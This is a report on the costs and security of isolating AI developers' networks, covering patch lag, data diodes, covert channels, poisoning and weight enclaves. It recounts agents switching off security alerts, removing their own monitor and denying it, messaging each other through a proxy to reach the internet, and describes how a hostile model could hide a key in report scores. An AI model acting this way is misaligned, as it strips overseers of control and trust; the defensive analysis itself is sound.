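If a company hires 300 people a year and vetting takes six months, about 150 of them will be waiting at any given time. The company can give them less sensitive work if it has enough, but some candidates will take another job instead. Slow accreditation and the shortage of SCIFs can also cause delays. A developer that builds and vets privately could avoid the official queue, unless it wants ISL5 and needs the government to clear its staff.

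People who leave also take what they know with them, so a company whose strict security rules drive researchers to a competitor has made its secrets less safe. Cale replies that people in the Israeli military kept the secrets on its air-gapped network because they understood why secrecy mattered, and he thinks AI staff could do the same. This may work less well for researchers who join a direct competitor, since their new employer is partly paying for their experience.

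### What agencies learned from moving work out

US intelligence agencies have also studied what they would gain if some staff worked outside SCIFs. In *Moving to the Unclassified*, another RAND report, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on telework, examined seven federal agencies that do some work outside government buildings, and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images.

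They found three main advantages: better access to outside experts, the ability to keep working in an emergency, and easier recruitment and retention. Agencies might also save money by granting fewer security clearances, but they would have to pay for new technology and might not save overall, so the authors advised them to decide mainly on other grounds. The main security risk was that someone would put classified information on an unclassified computer. Managers also had to work out how to evaluate people they couldn't see.

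Later papers support flexible work more strongly. *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, blames a "culture of insulation" for keeping intelligence staff in SCIFs and argues that COVID-19 won't be the last disruption. INSA says flexible work during the pandemic raised productivity and morale, but gives no data. It also says none of the many studies of remote work have focused on cleared intelligence staff.

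These advantages of leaving a SCIF suggest what people lose by working in one. But Weinbaum and colleagues studied unclassified work, so their findings don't show how much faster classified work would go on a connected network.

Their advice is still useful to an AI developer, which could leave recruitment, sales and most product design outside the boundary. The developer would need clear written rules about what counts as secret, and these may be harder to write for AI research than for intelligence. A satellite image can carry a classification label, but a researcher may not realize that a small change to the training code is valuable until it has worked.

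### Running the company's own models inside

AI tools may make isolation more expensive over time. Cale accepts another researcher's warning that working on an air-gapped network will mean a larger sacrifice as these tools improve, though he still thinks it is worth it. Suppose AI tools make a connected team g times as fast as it would be without them, and an isolated team h times as fast. The isolated team then takes

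g / h

times as long. If outside tools make the connected team 30 percent faster and the isolated team has none, the isolated team takes 1.3 times as long. If the tools become good enough to triple the connected team's speed, it takes three times as long.

A frontier developer can reply that it makes some of the best tools itself and can run them behind the air gap. ISL4 allows this, because it bans AI coding assistants only if they run elsewhere. If the developer's own model made the isolated team 2.7 times as fast while connected competitors tripled their speed, the penalty would fall to about 11 percent.

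Running a model behind an air gap is possible. *Classified frontier* (2026), an essay reposted on a blog, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases, for use on a supercomputer on a classified, air-gapped network. The blog is a weak source, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also concludes that proven technology is enough to build highly secure facilities for running models. It warns that their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for many uses. They are probably unsuitable for research, since researchers constantly change the software.

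The developer's own model would also replace only some of what staff lost. Staff might use ten products from other companies, and each would need a contract, an installation and computing power inside the facility. If a competitor released a better coding model, connected companies could use it the same day. The model inside couldn't search the live web, although the developer could give it stored pages, as Engadget reports OpenAI has done for training.

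Somebody also has to supervise the model. According to Clubic, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring in early October 2026 while doing ordinary programming tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI said both had taken routine instructions as permission. If a person must review all code that touches the weights, a model that writes code faster will also lengthen the reviewers' queue.

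A developer's own models could probably make up for most of the loss of outside coding assistants, as long as those models stay close to the best available. They would help much less with slow vetting or limits on travel, and not at all with having to live on site.

### Practicing before the air gap exists

Cale wants companies to find these problems while there is still time to solve them. In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short note to an AI company's head of security, he proposes recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and looking for a substitute for each. For example, the company could download Wikipedia and buy some employees a separate computer for social media to see whether they like it.

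He would also start testing secure tools for working with the weights early, so that engineers could try a first version, complain about it and go back to their old methods while the company improved it. If the company waited until it urgently needed the security, it would have to force everyone to use whatever it could build quickly. Similarly, a company might ban working from home in a crisis because nobody had time to set up a secure office nearby.

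This would make it less risky to build the ability to isolate now and switch it on later, and it would barely disrupt anyone's work. But a list of websites shows only what people use, and they may visit a site 50 times a day without needing it much.

### How to measure the slowdown

A developer could give matched teams the same tasks, with one team inside an isolated network and the other outside, and compare how long they take. The tasks should resemble real work, such as fixing a failed training run or adapting unfamiliar code, and the times should include waiting for data and reviewers. The isolated team would need a few weeks of practice first. The teams should later swap places and do a new set of tasks, in case one team is better.

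Small slowdowns would be hard to detect because research tasks vary so much in length. If r is the typical time inside divided by the typical time outside, a standard rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed on each side is

16 × σ² / (ln r)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the completion times. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 0.7, which means that many tasks take half or twice the typical time, the developer would need about 48 tasks on each side to detect a 50 percent slowdown. It would need about 236 to detect a 20 percent one. Comparing the two teams task by task should reduce these numbers, because some of the variation comes from the tasks themselves.

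The teams should also record what caused each delay. The developer could then repeat the test with a local AI model or more reviewers and see which helped more. The developer would have to count resignations and rejected job offers separately, since the timings don't include people who refuse to work inside. Volunteers for the trial may mind isolation less than their colleagues.

With a measured slowdown, a developer could estimate the price of isolation in computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A developer that is m months behind on methods would therefore need roughly

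2^(m/8)

times as much computing power to get the same result. If isolation cut its research speed by 20 percent for a year, it would end the year 2.4 months behind and need about 23 percent more computing power. This probably overstates the loss, because some of that progress came from published work, which the developer could still carry in.

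## Late patches and old software

Isolation delays software updates as well as slowing people down. A connected computer can install a fix within hours of its release, but an air-gapped computer can't install it until somebody brings it in. Engineers call the time between a fix's release and its installation "patch lag".

### How an update gets inside

On an isolated network, an update typically goes through seven steps:

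1. Somebody outside notices the fix and downloads it to a connected computer.
2. They check the publisher's digital signature, which reveals whether anyone has altered the file since the publisher signed it.
3. They scan the file for malware.
4. They move it across the boundary on a disc or through a one-way link.
5. Engineers inside install it on a copy of the real system to see what breaks.
6. Whoever is responsible for the network approves it.
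7. Administrators install it during a maintenance window, a period when they may restart machines.

Each of these steps can be quick, but may have to wait for a busy person or a scheduled date. Staff also tend to import updates in batches, because that is less work than checking each one as it comes out.

Patches are particularly awkward to test in an AI cluster. The AI data centers that Guo and Tomlinson describe run several layers of software, including system software, deep learning libraries and tools that distribute computing jobs. A new chip driver may require a new version of a library, which may slightly change the results of a training run.

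Restarts also cost money. If $3 billion of idle chips lose $50 million in value a month, as estimated earlier, shutting them all down for a day wastes about $1.6 million. But a connected developer also has to test updates and restart machines, so isolation mainly adds the checks on updates outside the isolated network and the wait for the next transfer.

Each import also gives attackers a possible way in. A valid signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, or that nobody broke into the publisher's systems before it signed the file. If each delivery had a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying hostile code that the checks miss, the chance of importing some within a year would be about 5 percent with weekly deliveries and 0.4 percent with quarterly ones, though the real difference is smaller because a quarterly batch contains about as many files as 13 weekly ones. Waiting does help,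 because somebody else may discover a hostile update before the developer imports it. A developer could therefore import urgent security fixes at once and let everything else wait a month.

### How many flaws stay open

Suppose vendors release fixes for r relevant flaws a month, staff import updates every T months, and testing and approval take another d months. A fix released at a random moment waits T/2 months on average for the next import, then d months more. The average number of flaws that have a fix but are still open inside is therefore

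open flaws = r × (T/2 + d).

The table uses an illustrative rate of 20 flaws a month.

| Imports | One month of testing | One week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 50 | 35 |
| Monthly | 30 | 15 |
| Weekly | 22.5 | 7.5 |

Faster imports achieve little if testing stays slow. Even if updates arrived the moment vendors released them, a month of testing would leave 20 flaws open. The formula also leaves out flaws that have no fix yet, which are open on every network. Stuxnet used one such flaw in Windows printing.

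A developer would have to replace these inputs with measurements from its own network. Some SIPRNet circuits had not reached an acceptable risk rating within two years, a hint that weaknesses on isolated networks can last far longer than a few months. But the rating presumably covers more than missing updates, so the two years don't measure patch lag.

Connected networks can be badly out of date too. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out AI chips. Between April and July 2026, the testers broke out of their own share of some machines and saw information about other customers, including a national intelligence agency. They relied only on public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old.

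Those companies could have downloaded the fixes at any time. Some of the problems were bad settings, which no update would have corrected. Once the testers reported the problems, every company either fixed them or confirmed in writing that it was doing so within 90 days. Late updates are therefore partly due to inattention, and a well-run isolated network might install them sooner than a carelessly run connected one.

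### When an old flaw matters

A flaw that no attacker can reach does no harm. To see how much this could be worth, suppose that each open flaw has a 2 percent chance of being useful to a particular attacker who gets in. The chance that at least one of n flaws is useful is

1 − 0.98^n,

or about 64 percent with 50 open flaws and 14 percent with 7.5. Now suppose that attackers have a 50 percent chance of getting into a connected network in a given year and a 2 percent chance of getting into an isolated one. If the connected network has 7.5 open flaws and the isolated one has 50, the chance of a successful attack is about 7 percent on the connected network and 1.3 percent on the isolated one. The isolated network is safer unless attackers' chance of getting in exceeds about 11 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.)

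The comparison reverses once hostile software is inside both networks. Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET warns that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". Stuxnet spread inside networks partly through the printing flaw, which had no fix at the time. But an attacker who knows a network is months behind on updates can use published flaws instead of finding new ones.

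AI developers have a particular reason to worry about this, because the model they are training may be the hostile software. Nanos and colleagues give a timeline of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On May 8, an agent trying to get internet access attacked a package proxy, a server that fetches outside software so that closed-off machines can install it. Other agents began leaving messages for one another on the proxy, and by May 26 they had used it to reach the internet.

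OpenAI discovered this in early July, patched the proxy and deleted the messages. The agents had a new message board by July 8. They then used a flaw in the Linux operating system to gain more control. OpenAI described the flaw only as public and recent. Nanos and colleagues guess that it was one published on May 23, at least six weeks before the agents used it. If they are right and a fix came out the same day, more than two-thirds of networks that imported patches quarterly and tested them for a month would still have been vulnerable. No network that imported patches weekly and tested them for a week would have been vulnerable.

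Quick updates would have solved only part of the problem. The agents also found a flaw in the proxy that apparently nobody had published, so there was no fix to install. They could reach the internet through the proxy only because it had a live connection, which a true air gap would have removed. Even then, they could have used an offline copy of the proxy to pass messages.

### Faster discovery of flaws

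If AI finds flaws faster, r goes up. At 40 flaws a month, quarterly imports and a month of testing would leave 100 flaws unpatched. To get back to 50, the developer would have to halve the average wait, such as by importing monthly and testing in about three weeks.

So far the evidence for such a rise is mixed. Nanos and colleagues expected a sharp increase in published flaws and mostly didn't find one. Their quarterly counts for five standard tools in AI clusters, including Nvidia's chip driver and the programming library PyTorch, showed no clear rise. Linux was on course for a record number of published flaws in August 2026, but its June count was about average.

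Reports did increase across Nvidia's and AMD's wider AI software. According to the paper, heavier use and frequent changes probably explain this better than AI bug-hunting does, and programmers using AI may be adding new flaws. Either way, a developer running this software has more fixes to import. Reports also rose among members of Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies an Anthropic model to search their own software for flaws. But those companies look good if they report many fixes, and many other comparisons in the paper found nothing.

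Published counts of flaws may also not reflect the change, because an official entry takes at least a week to publish and reviewers have more reports than they can handle. Google's Chrome team says its bug fixes have risen sharply with the help of AI agents, and describes a flaw that had been in its code for 13 years.

AI could make old flaws more dangerous even if r stays the same. Nanos and colleagues argue that freely available models make it trivial to turn a published description into a working attack. In the example above, if each open flaw's chance of being useful rose from 2 to 4 percent, the chance that an attacker inside would find at least one useful flaw among 50 would rise from 64 to 87 percent.

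Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press story that Anthropic's Mythos model identified weaknesses in secure US government systems during a test. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The anonymous official quoted by the Associated Press made a weaker claim, since a model can identify a weakness without exploiting it. It is unclear from either account whether the model started inside the networks or whether the flaws already had fixes. If it started inside, the test is little evidence of how well isolation keeps outsiders out, but it suggests that an intruder who got in would find many weaknesses to exploit.

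Defenders can use the same tools. Google says it has fully automated finding and fixing some bugs, and an isolated developer could run its own model inside the facility to look for flaws and test updates. This would shorten d, at least until human approval of the results became the bottleneck.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

A copy of an AI model behind an air gap goes out of date for much the same reasons as other software. Its users fall behind people outside, though the copy doesn't become less secure merely because a better model exists. The best-documented example of this lag is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

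On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, and eventually delivered o3, which it had released to the public in April.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the weights arrived in locked briefcases in May 2025. Scientists first used the model for general research, and the lab moved Venado to a secure network in August so they could use the model for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on August 28 that o3 was running on a classified network, but did not describe the delivery.

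The model therefore arrived about one month after its public release and was available for classified work after about four. Carrying the weights by hand can't explain much of the delay, since copying even a terabyte takes a few hours at ordinary network speeds. The longer waits were for the agreement and for the computer to be moved. By the time the lab announced its "latest" OpenAI reasoning model, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

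Vox reports that moving Venado also cut off a number of scientific projects, which was one big reason the lab planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work.

### Deadlines for new models

The US government now wants models to arrive much faster. In a January 9, 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The deadline isn't specific to classified networks, but the memo also calls for leading models at all classification levels.

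The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, orders intelligence agencies as well as the military to make frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay", but sets no deadline for this. Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement so that staff no longer lag behind the public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that eight AI companies agreed in May to provide their technology on the military's classified networks.

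These orders set targets but don't show whether agencies meet them. The June memorandum also requires rigorous testing and forbids vendors to make material changes to a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Vendors therefore can't push a new version straight to users, as they do for the public. A 30-day limit leaves little time for all seven steps. The January memo created a board that can waive some requirements, but the board meets monthly, so a request would wait about two weeks on average for the next meeting.

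The effect of a deadline depends on how often companies release models:

average number of releases behind = lag / time between releases.

If a company releases a model every two months, a one-month lag leaves users one release behind half the time. A six-month lag leaves them three behind. A hurried check is also risky, because people outside have had the least time to study the newest model. The War Department openly accepts this, writing in its memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

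For some work, a newer commercial model may not be much better than an older one. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories says that commercial models often fall short on nuclear weapons questions because they weren't trained on the classified data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a prototype trained on data from all three. Each lab trains a copy on its own data, and the labs then average the copies' weights without exchanging the data.

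This lets the labs improve a model without waiting for a delivery, but it doesn't give them the general advances that companies make outside. If they adopt a newer commercial model to get those advances, they will probably have to repeat the training on classified data. The prototype also runs on open-source software from Nvidia and Meta, which the labs also have to keep up to date.

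## Moving data across the boundary

Almost every isolated network has to exchange data with the outside, if only to bring in updates and take out results. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona note that two completely isolated networks can't leak anything to each other, but they look for another solution because "we would like some data". The safety of an isolated network therefore depends largely on how data crosses the boundary.

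There are three main ways to move data across the boundary. Staff can carry it by hand on removable media. They can send it through a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Or they can use a cross-domain solution, an approved system that inspects data and passes it between networks of different sensitivity. Many cross-domain solutions contain diodes.

### Carrying data by hand

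Hand-carrying can move a lot of data. Somebody who takes a 10-terabyte drive across once a day achieves an average rate of

8 × 10^13 bits / 86,400 seconds ≈ 930 million bits per second,

nearly as much as a 1-gigabit connection running all day. The wait for the next trip matters more for small, urgent items such as software fixes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* actually requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for a weight enclave's outbound limit. It speculates that developers could train one model at several sites by carrying updates between them once a day.

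The people who carry data across an air gap are its weak point. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* calls air gaps "labour intensive and prone to poor operational practice". Nexor sells data diodes, so it has an interest in saying this, but the many infections that crossed air gaps on USB drives support the claim. Write-once discs that staff destroy inside the boundary can't carry files back out, but they add work.

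### How a data diode works

A typical data diode has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with an optical fiber between them. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so no software on either side can send data back through the diode. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it relies on software and settings that an attacker may be able to change.

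Ordinary file transfers don't work over such a link. Normally, the receiving computer keeps acknowledging what has arrived, and the sender repeats anything that got lost. No acknowledgement can come back through a diode, so the owner needs a relay server on each side:

1. A computer on the sending network gives the file to the sending relay, which acknowledges it in the normal way.
2. The sending relay splits the file into numbered packets and transmits them without waiting for a reply.
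3. The receiving relay checks for missing or damaged packets and puts the file back together.
4. The receiving relay delivers the file to a computer on its own network, again in the normal way.

BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes a commercial version, with software for the one-way transfer and a specially secured operating system.

The simplest way to deal with lost packets is to send everything more than once. If each packet has a chance p of being lost, the chance of losing all k copies is p^k. Ten terabytes is 10 billion packets of 1,000 bytes. At a hypothetical loss rate of one in a million, a single transmission loses about 10,000 of them. If every packet is sent twice, the chance of losing both copies of even one packet is about 1 percent.

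This assumes that losses are independent. If the receiving relay restarts, it loses everything that arrives in the meantime, so the second copy should come some time after the first. Error-correcting codes are more efficient than sending a second copy. The sender adds extra packets calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct missing ones.

If a file still arrives incomplete, someone inside has to phone the sending side and ask for it again. The call is a return path, though a slow one that a person controls.

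### The Pump

In the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to transfer data reliably without opening a full return path. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) reports that they needed to copy databases from a less secret network to a more secret one. Their device, the Pump, first appeared in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993).

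The Pump sits between the two networks. It holds each incoming message in a temporary buffer and acknowledges it to the sender, then passes the message to the secret network when that network is ready. The sender receives nothing directly from the secret network.

Even these acknowledgements can leak information through their timing. When the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until the secret side removes one. Hostile software on the secret side can let the buffer fill and then vary how long it waits before each removal. An accomplice on the other side times the acknowledgements and reads a quick one as 0 and a slow one as 1.

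Suppose a quick acknowledgement takes one unit of time and a slow one takes two. The number of different messages that fit into t units is

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2),

because every message ends in either a quick signal or a slow one. This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 per unit of time, which works out at log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per unit. Using more than two lengths of delay can raise this to at most 1 bit per unit.

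Kang and Moskowitz reduced the leak by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. The Pump sets the average delay to match the secret side's recent average speed, so the buffer rarely fills and one slow response barely changes anything. They put the worst-case leak at

1 / (n × t) bits per second,

where n is the number of messages the buffer holds and t is the minimum time for an acknowledgement, in seconds. Without the Pump's protection it would be 1/t. If t is a millisecond and the buffer holds 1,000 messages, the worst case falls from 1,000 bits per second to 1, which is far too slow for stealing model weights but still fast enough for a short key. For one kind of attack, Kang and Moskowitz argued for this limit informally and did not prove it.

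The leak never falls to zero. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that many practical systems can never eliminate such leaks, because users need to know whether their data arrived. They also show why an average rate can be misleading. Imagine a channel that takes one second to send its first bit and twice as long for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 seconds, so the long-run rate,

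n / (2^n − 1),

approaches zero. But the channel still delivers its first four bits in 15 seconds. A developer that limits outgoing data should therefore also limit short bursts, since a low daily average could hide a stolen key.

The laboratory built the Pump but had "manufacturing and certification difficulties", according to the abstract of *The Pump*, the laboratory's own history of the project by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck. A diode is probably easier to certify, because an inspector only has to confirm that no data can flow back, while certifying the Pump requires accepting an argument about how much information gets back.

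### What each direction protects

NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* distinguishes two uses for diodes, protecting secrets and protecting equipment. The two uses usually require data to flow in opposite directions.

| Diodes installed | What they protect | What can still go wrong | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward only | Secrets can't leave through the link | Malware or poisoned data can come in | Bringing public information into a classified network |
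| Outward only | Outsiders can't tamper with the inside through the link | Secrets can leave | Sending readings out of a power station |
| One each way | Neither secrets nor equipment completely | Harmful data can come in and secrets can leave | Answering requests from outside |

Installing one diode in each direction restores a two-way link, although a slow and awkward one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that an attacker can send hostile software inward and use it to leak secrets through the return path. The agency's current rules, in *Gateways* (2026), require separate inward and outward paths with independent checks on each, so that an attacker has to defeat both sets. *Diodes* (2025), from New Zealand's equivalent agency, the GCSB, recommends that owners also monitor how much data crosses, because a sudden change may indicate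 an attack.

An inward diode suits AI training, which has to bring in huge amounts of data and send out much less. Serving users requires traffic in both directions, and RAND's design for an isolated inference data center uses diodes for this. An inward diode does little for a developer worried mainly about sabotage. An outward one would help, but training data would then have to come in some other way.

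A diode ends the air gap under the strict definition, because data now crosses automatically. NCC Group, which sells diodes, claims they create a network "more secure than an air gap". That is plausible if the diode fully replaces staff carrying USB drives in and out all week, but less convincing if it replaces a few carefully checked deliveries a month. A diode is always open in one direction, so an attacker outside can keep sending hostile files until one gets past the checks.

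### What a cross-domain solution adds

A diode lets data flow in only one direction but does not inspect it. A cross-domain solution also inspects the data. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* describes a typical import, in which one diode carries the file into an inspection zone and a second carries it onward if it passes inspection.

Several checks can take place as data crosses the boundary. The system can reject any file that doesn't match the rules for its format. It can also rebuild the file by copying its text or images into a new one, which leaves most hidden programs behind. Malware scanners search for known threats, and a "detonation chamber" opens the file on a sealed-off computer to see what it does. Content rules can block particular words or secrecy markings on the way out. The Australian agency recommends blocking everything except data known to be good. A person can review anything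 the software can neither approve nor reject.

These checks work best on simple data, such as messages in a fixed format. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data. A system that handles complex files can therefore slow a leak but is unlikely to stop it completely.

Even a simple format can carry hidden data. A message that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits. A whole-number test score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits, so a report with 50 such scores could carry up to 333 bits. A hostile model that controlled all 50 scores could send out a 256-bit key in one report that passed every format check. Rounding each score to the nearest ten would cut the maximum to about 173 bits, so the model would need two reports.

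The US government restricts which cross-domain products its agencies can install. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office of that name sets the security requirements and oversees testing. Its "Raise the Bar" program covers every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and every one sold for export. Products that pass go on an official list.

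Even a listed product needs approval before anyone can install it. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024), a unit may request only listed products. An Army office then confirms that the unit needs one, and two boards must approve it before use. Approval for one purpose does not automatically cover another, because the data and threats may differ. In Australia, owners must test cross domain solutions at least every six months and have them reassessed at least every two years.

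Official sources give little information about how long approval takes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its X-ARBITOR went through "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment before it joined the list. The Army's later approvals would take more time. No official price appears to be public. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* says that the stricter rules will affect cost and performance and cause some vendors to leave the market. Owl sells these systems and so has a commercial interest, but fewer vendors would probably mean higher prices.

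An AI developer with no classified information could skip these approvals, but, as with a SCIF, it would lose the outside review. It might also struggle to find out which products had passed, since the Army policy directs readers to a copy of the list on SIPRNet.

### Checking training data

Suppose a developer imports 10 terabytes of training data a day through a 10-gigabit-per-second diode. The transfer takes

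8 × 10^13 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Sending everything twice takes 4.4 hours. Running all day, the diode could carry 108 terabytes. The developer therefore has plenty of capacity for imports, and the difficulty is checking what it imports.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all outside data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes automated screening. This applies to text, images, video, audio and code, regardless of their intended use. People must review at least a sample of the items that the software flags or can't decide on.

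The standard addresses the threat of poisoned data, which an attacker writes so that a model trained on it learns something harmful. The model might, for example, behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. A poisoned web page can be ordinary text with no malware in it, so it would pass a format check, and rebuilding the file would preserve the poisoned text. The attacker can publish the page and wait for the developer to collect it, without breaking into anything. A memorandum from the Israeli research institute INSS (2026) covers other routes, including Wikipedia, open-source platforms and the workers who label data.

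A small amount of poisoned training data may be enough to corrupt a model. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. In 10 terabytes of text, that share is 100 megabytes, or about 33,000 of 3.3 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

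Suppose the screening software catches 90 percent of the poisoned pages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the clean ones (both rates are invented). Each day it would flag about 30,000 poisoned pages and 3.3 million clean ones. If a reviewer can check 500 pages a day, the developer would need about 6,700 reviewers to check them all. The developer could instead discard everything the software flags and lose only 0.1 percent of its clean data. That loss might still matter if the software kept flagging pages on the same valuable subject, such as computer security.

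Discarding flagged pages does nothing about the 3,300 poisoned pages a day that the software misses. A skilled attacker could also test pages on similar software and publish only those that pass, so the real number might be much higher. The standard calls reliable detection "an open research problem" and says the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. How to test and certify the detection software is also an open question, according to the SL5 Task Force. Checking the finished model may not reveal the poisoning, because a poisoned model can behave normally in almost every test.

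Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that developers keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model. An insider then couldn't quietly add poisoned files after the data was screened, and investigators who later found a poisoned source could see which models had used it. The record wouldn't reveal poison that the screening had missed.

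A connected developer has the same problem, since it trains on much the same web pages. Isolation gives a developer one advantage, because all outside data has to come through a few controlled points where somebody can check it. Importing less makes the checking easier. A developer that collects 10 terabytes once and uses them for a year can spend months examining them, whereas importing 10 new terabytes every day would give it 365 times as much to check over the year.

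## Partial isolation

If a company isolates all its staff, someone has to check every dataset, software library and web page that its researchers want to bring in. The company can reduce that traffic by isolating fewer machines. It then has to decide whether it mainly wants to stop thieves from reaching the weights or to stop a model from reaching the outside world, because a measure that does one may do little for the other.

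### Weight enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft, contains the most detailed design, which has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped research network that can link several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, through encrypted connections. The rest of the company can stay on ordinary networks.

The inner layer consists of weight enclaves. These hold the machines that train the model, run it, fine-tune it (adjust it with further training) or examine its internal workings, because all of this work needs direct access to the weights.

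Machines in an enclave run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Nobody can type code into a live session there, as AI researchers normally do, so a researcher who wants to try something new on the weights has to write the code elsewhere and submit it. Staff can test unreviewed code in confined environments on the wider research network. The model's own experiments also run there, on code that it sends out from the enclave. Code written by the model therefore can't run next to the model's weights unless somebody has tested and signed it.

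A spy who takes over a researcher's terminal can query the model and read its answers, but he can't open the weight files. If he also breaks into an enclave, a hardware limit on outgoing data still slows him down. He needs neither step to steal research methods, because the code and notes are on the wider network, where only the outer air gap and the staff protect them.

The task force hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how low the outbound limit should be. The first choice could greatly affect the price, because a developer can put a shielded rack in an existing hall, while a separate building might take years. The draft contains no measures designed specifically for a hostile model, though the task force expects many of the defenses against states to work against such a model too.

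### Training one model at several sites

Each enclave must fit inside one facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, which could make it very hard to train one model across several sites.

When two sites train a model together, each typically keeps a full copy and works through different data. They then combine what they have learned so that the copies stay the same. Each exchange can be about as large as the model itself. If the sites exchange 1 terabyte every ten seconds, they need a connection that carries

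8 × 10^12 bits / 10 seconds = 800 billion bits per second.

With outbound traffic limited to 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 93 days. It would still take 2.2 hours if engineers compressed the data a thousandfold.

The task force imagines daily deliveries by hand. Between deliveries, each site would complete 8,640 of those ten-second steps alone, and the copies of the model would diverge. The task force accepts that its rule may make training across sites infeasible. It suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, might work. This probably suits daily deliveries better than other kinds of training, because a site can keep making attempts for hours with a slightly old copy.

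The rule is so strict because someone could also use a fast link between enclaves to take the weights out quickly. The outbound limit couldn't apply to that link, so only encryption would protect the weights. The task force is unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and it has asked for evidence. In the meantime, a developer that wants to be able to switch to SL5 later has a reason to put its largest cluster in one place, if it can get enough electricity there.

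### What an outbound limit achieves

A limit on outbound data slows the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. For three limits, the table shows how long a thief would take to send out the 1-terabyte example model and how much text the model could send to its users. Models produce text in chunks called tokens, and the table assumes four bytes per token and 50 tokens a second for each user.

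| Outbound limit | Time for the model to leave | Tokens per second | Users at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million | 62,500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,250 | 625 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | About 310 | 6 |

Slowing a thief down is useful mainly because it gives the company time to catch him. Suppose its monitoring has a 2 percent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. The chance that the thief finishes unnoticed after t days is

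0.98^t,

which is about 98 percent for the 22-hour theft and 15 percent for the 93-day one. Over 25 years it is practically zero, and the model would be long obsolete anyway. Stopping a thief halfway also helps more than it would with documents, because half of a model's weights are probably not much use without the rest.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. In September 2026, according to Clubic, an OpenAI model that had reached the internet kept working for nearly two and a half hours before staff stopped it, although they had received an alert within 12 minutes. In that time, a thief could have copied the whole example model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, or about 11 percent of it at 100 megabits per second.

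A developer can't set the limit below what its users need. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second sends

100,000 × 4 bytes × 8 = 3.2 million bits per second.

A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the model in 29 days. If the service produced 10 million tokens a second, he would need only about seven hours. The longest delay that a limit can guarantee without cutting off users is therefore

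size of the weights / rate of legitimate traffic.

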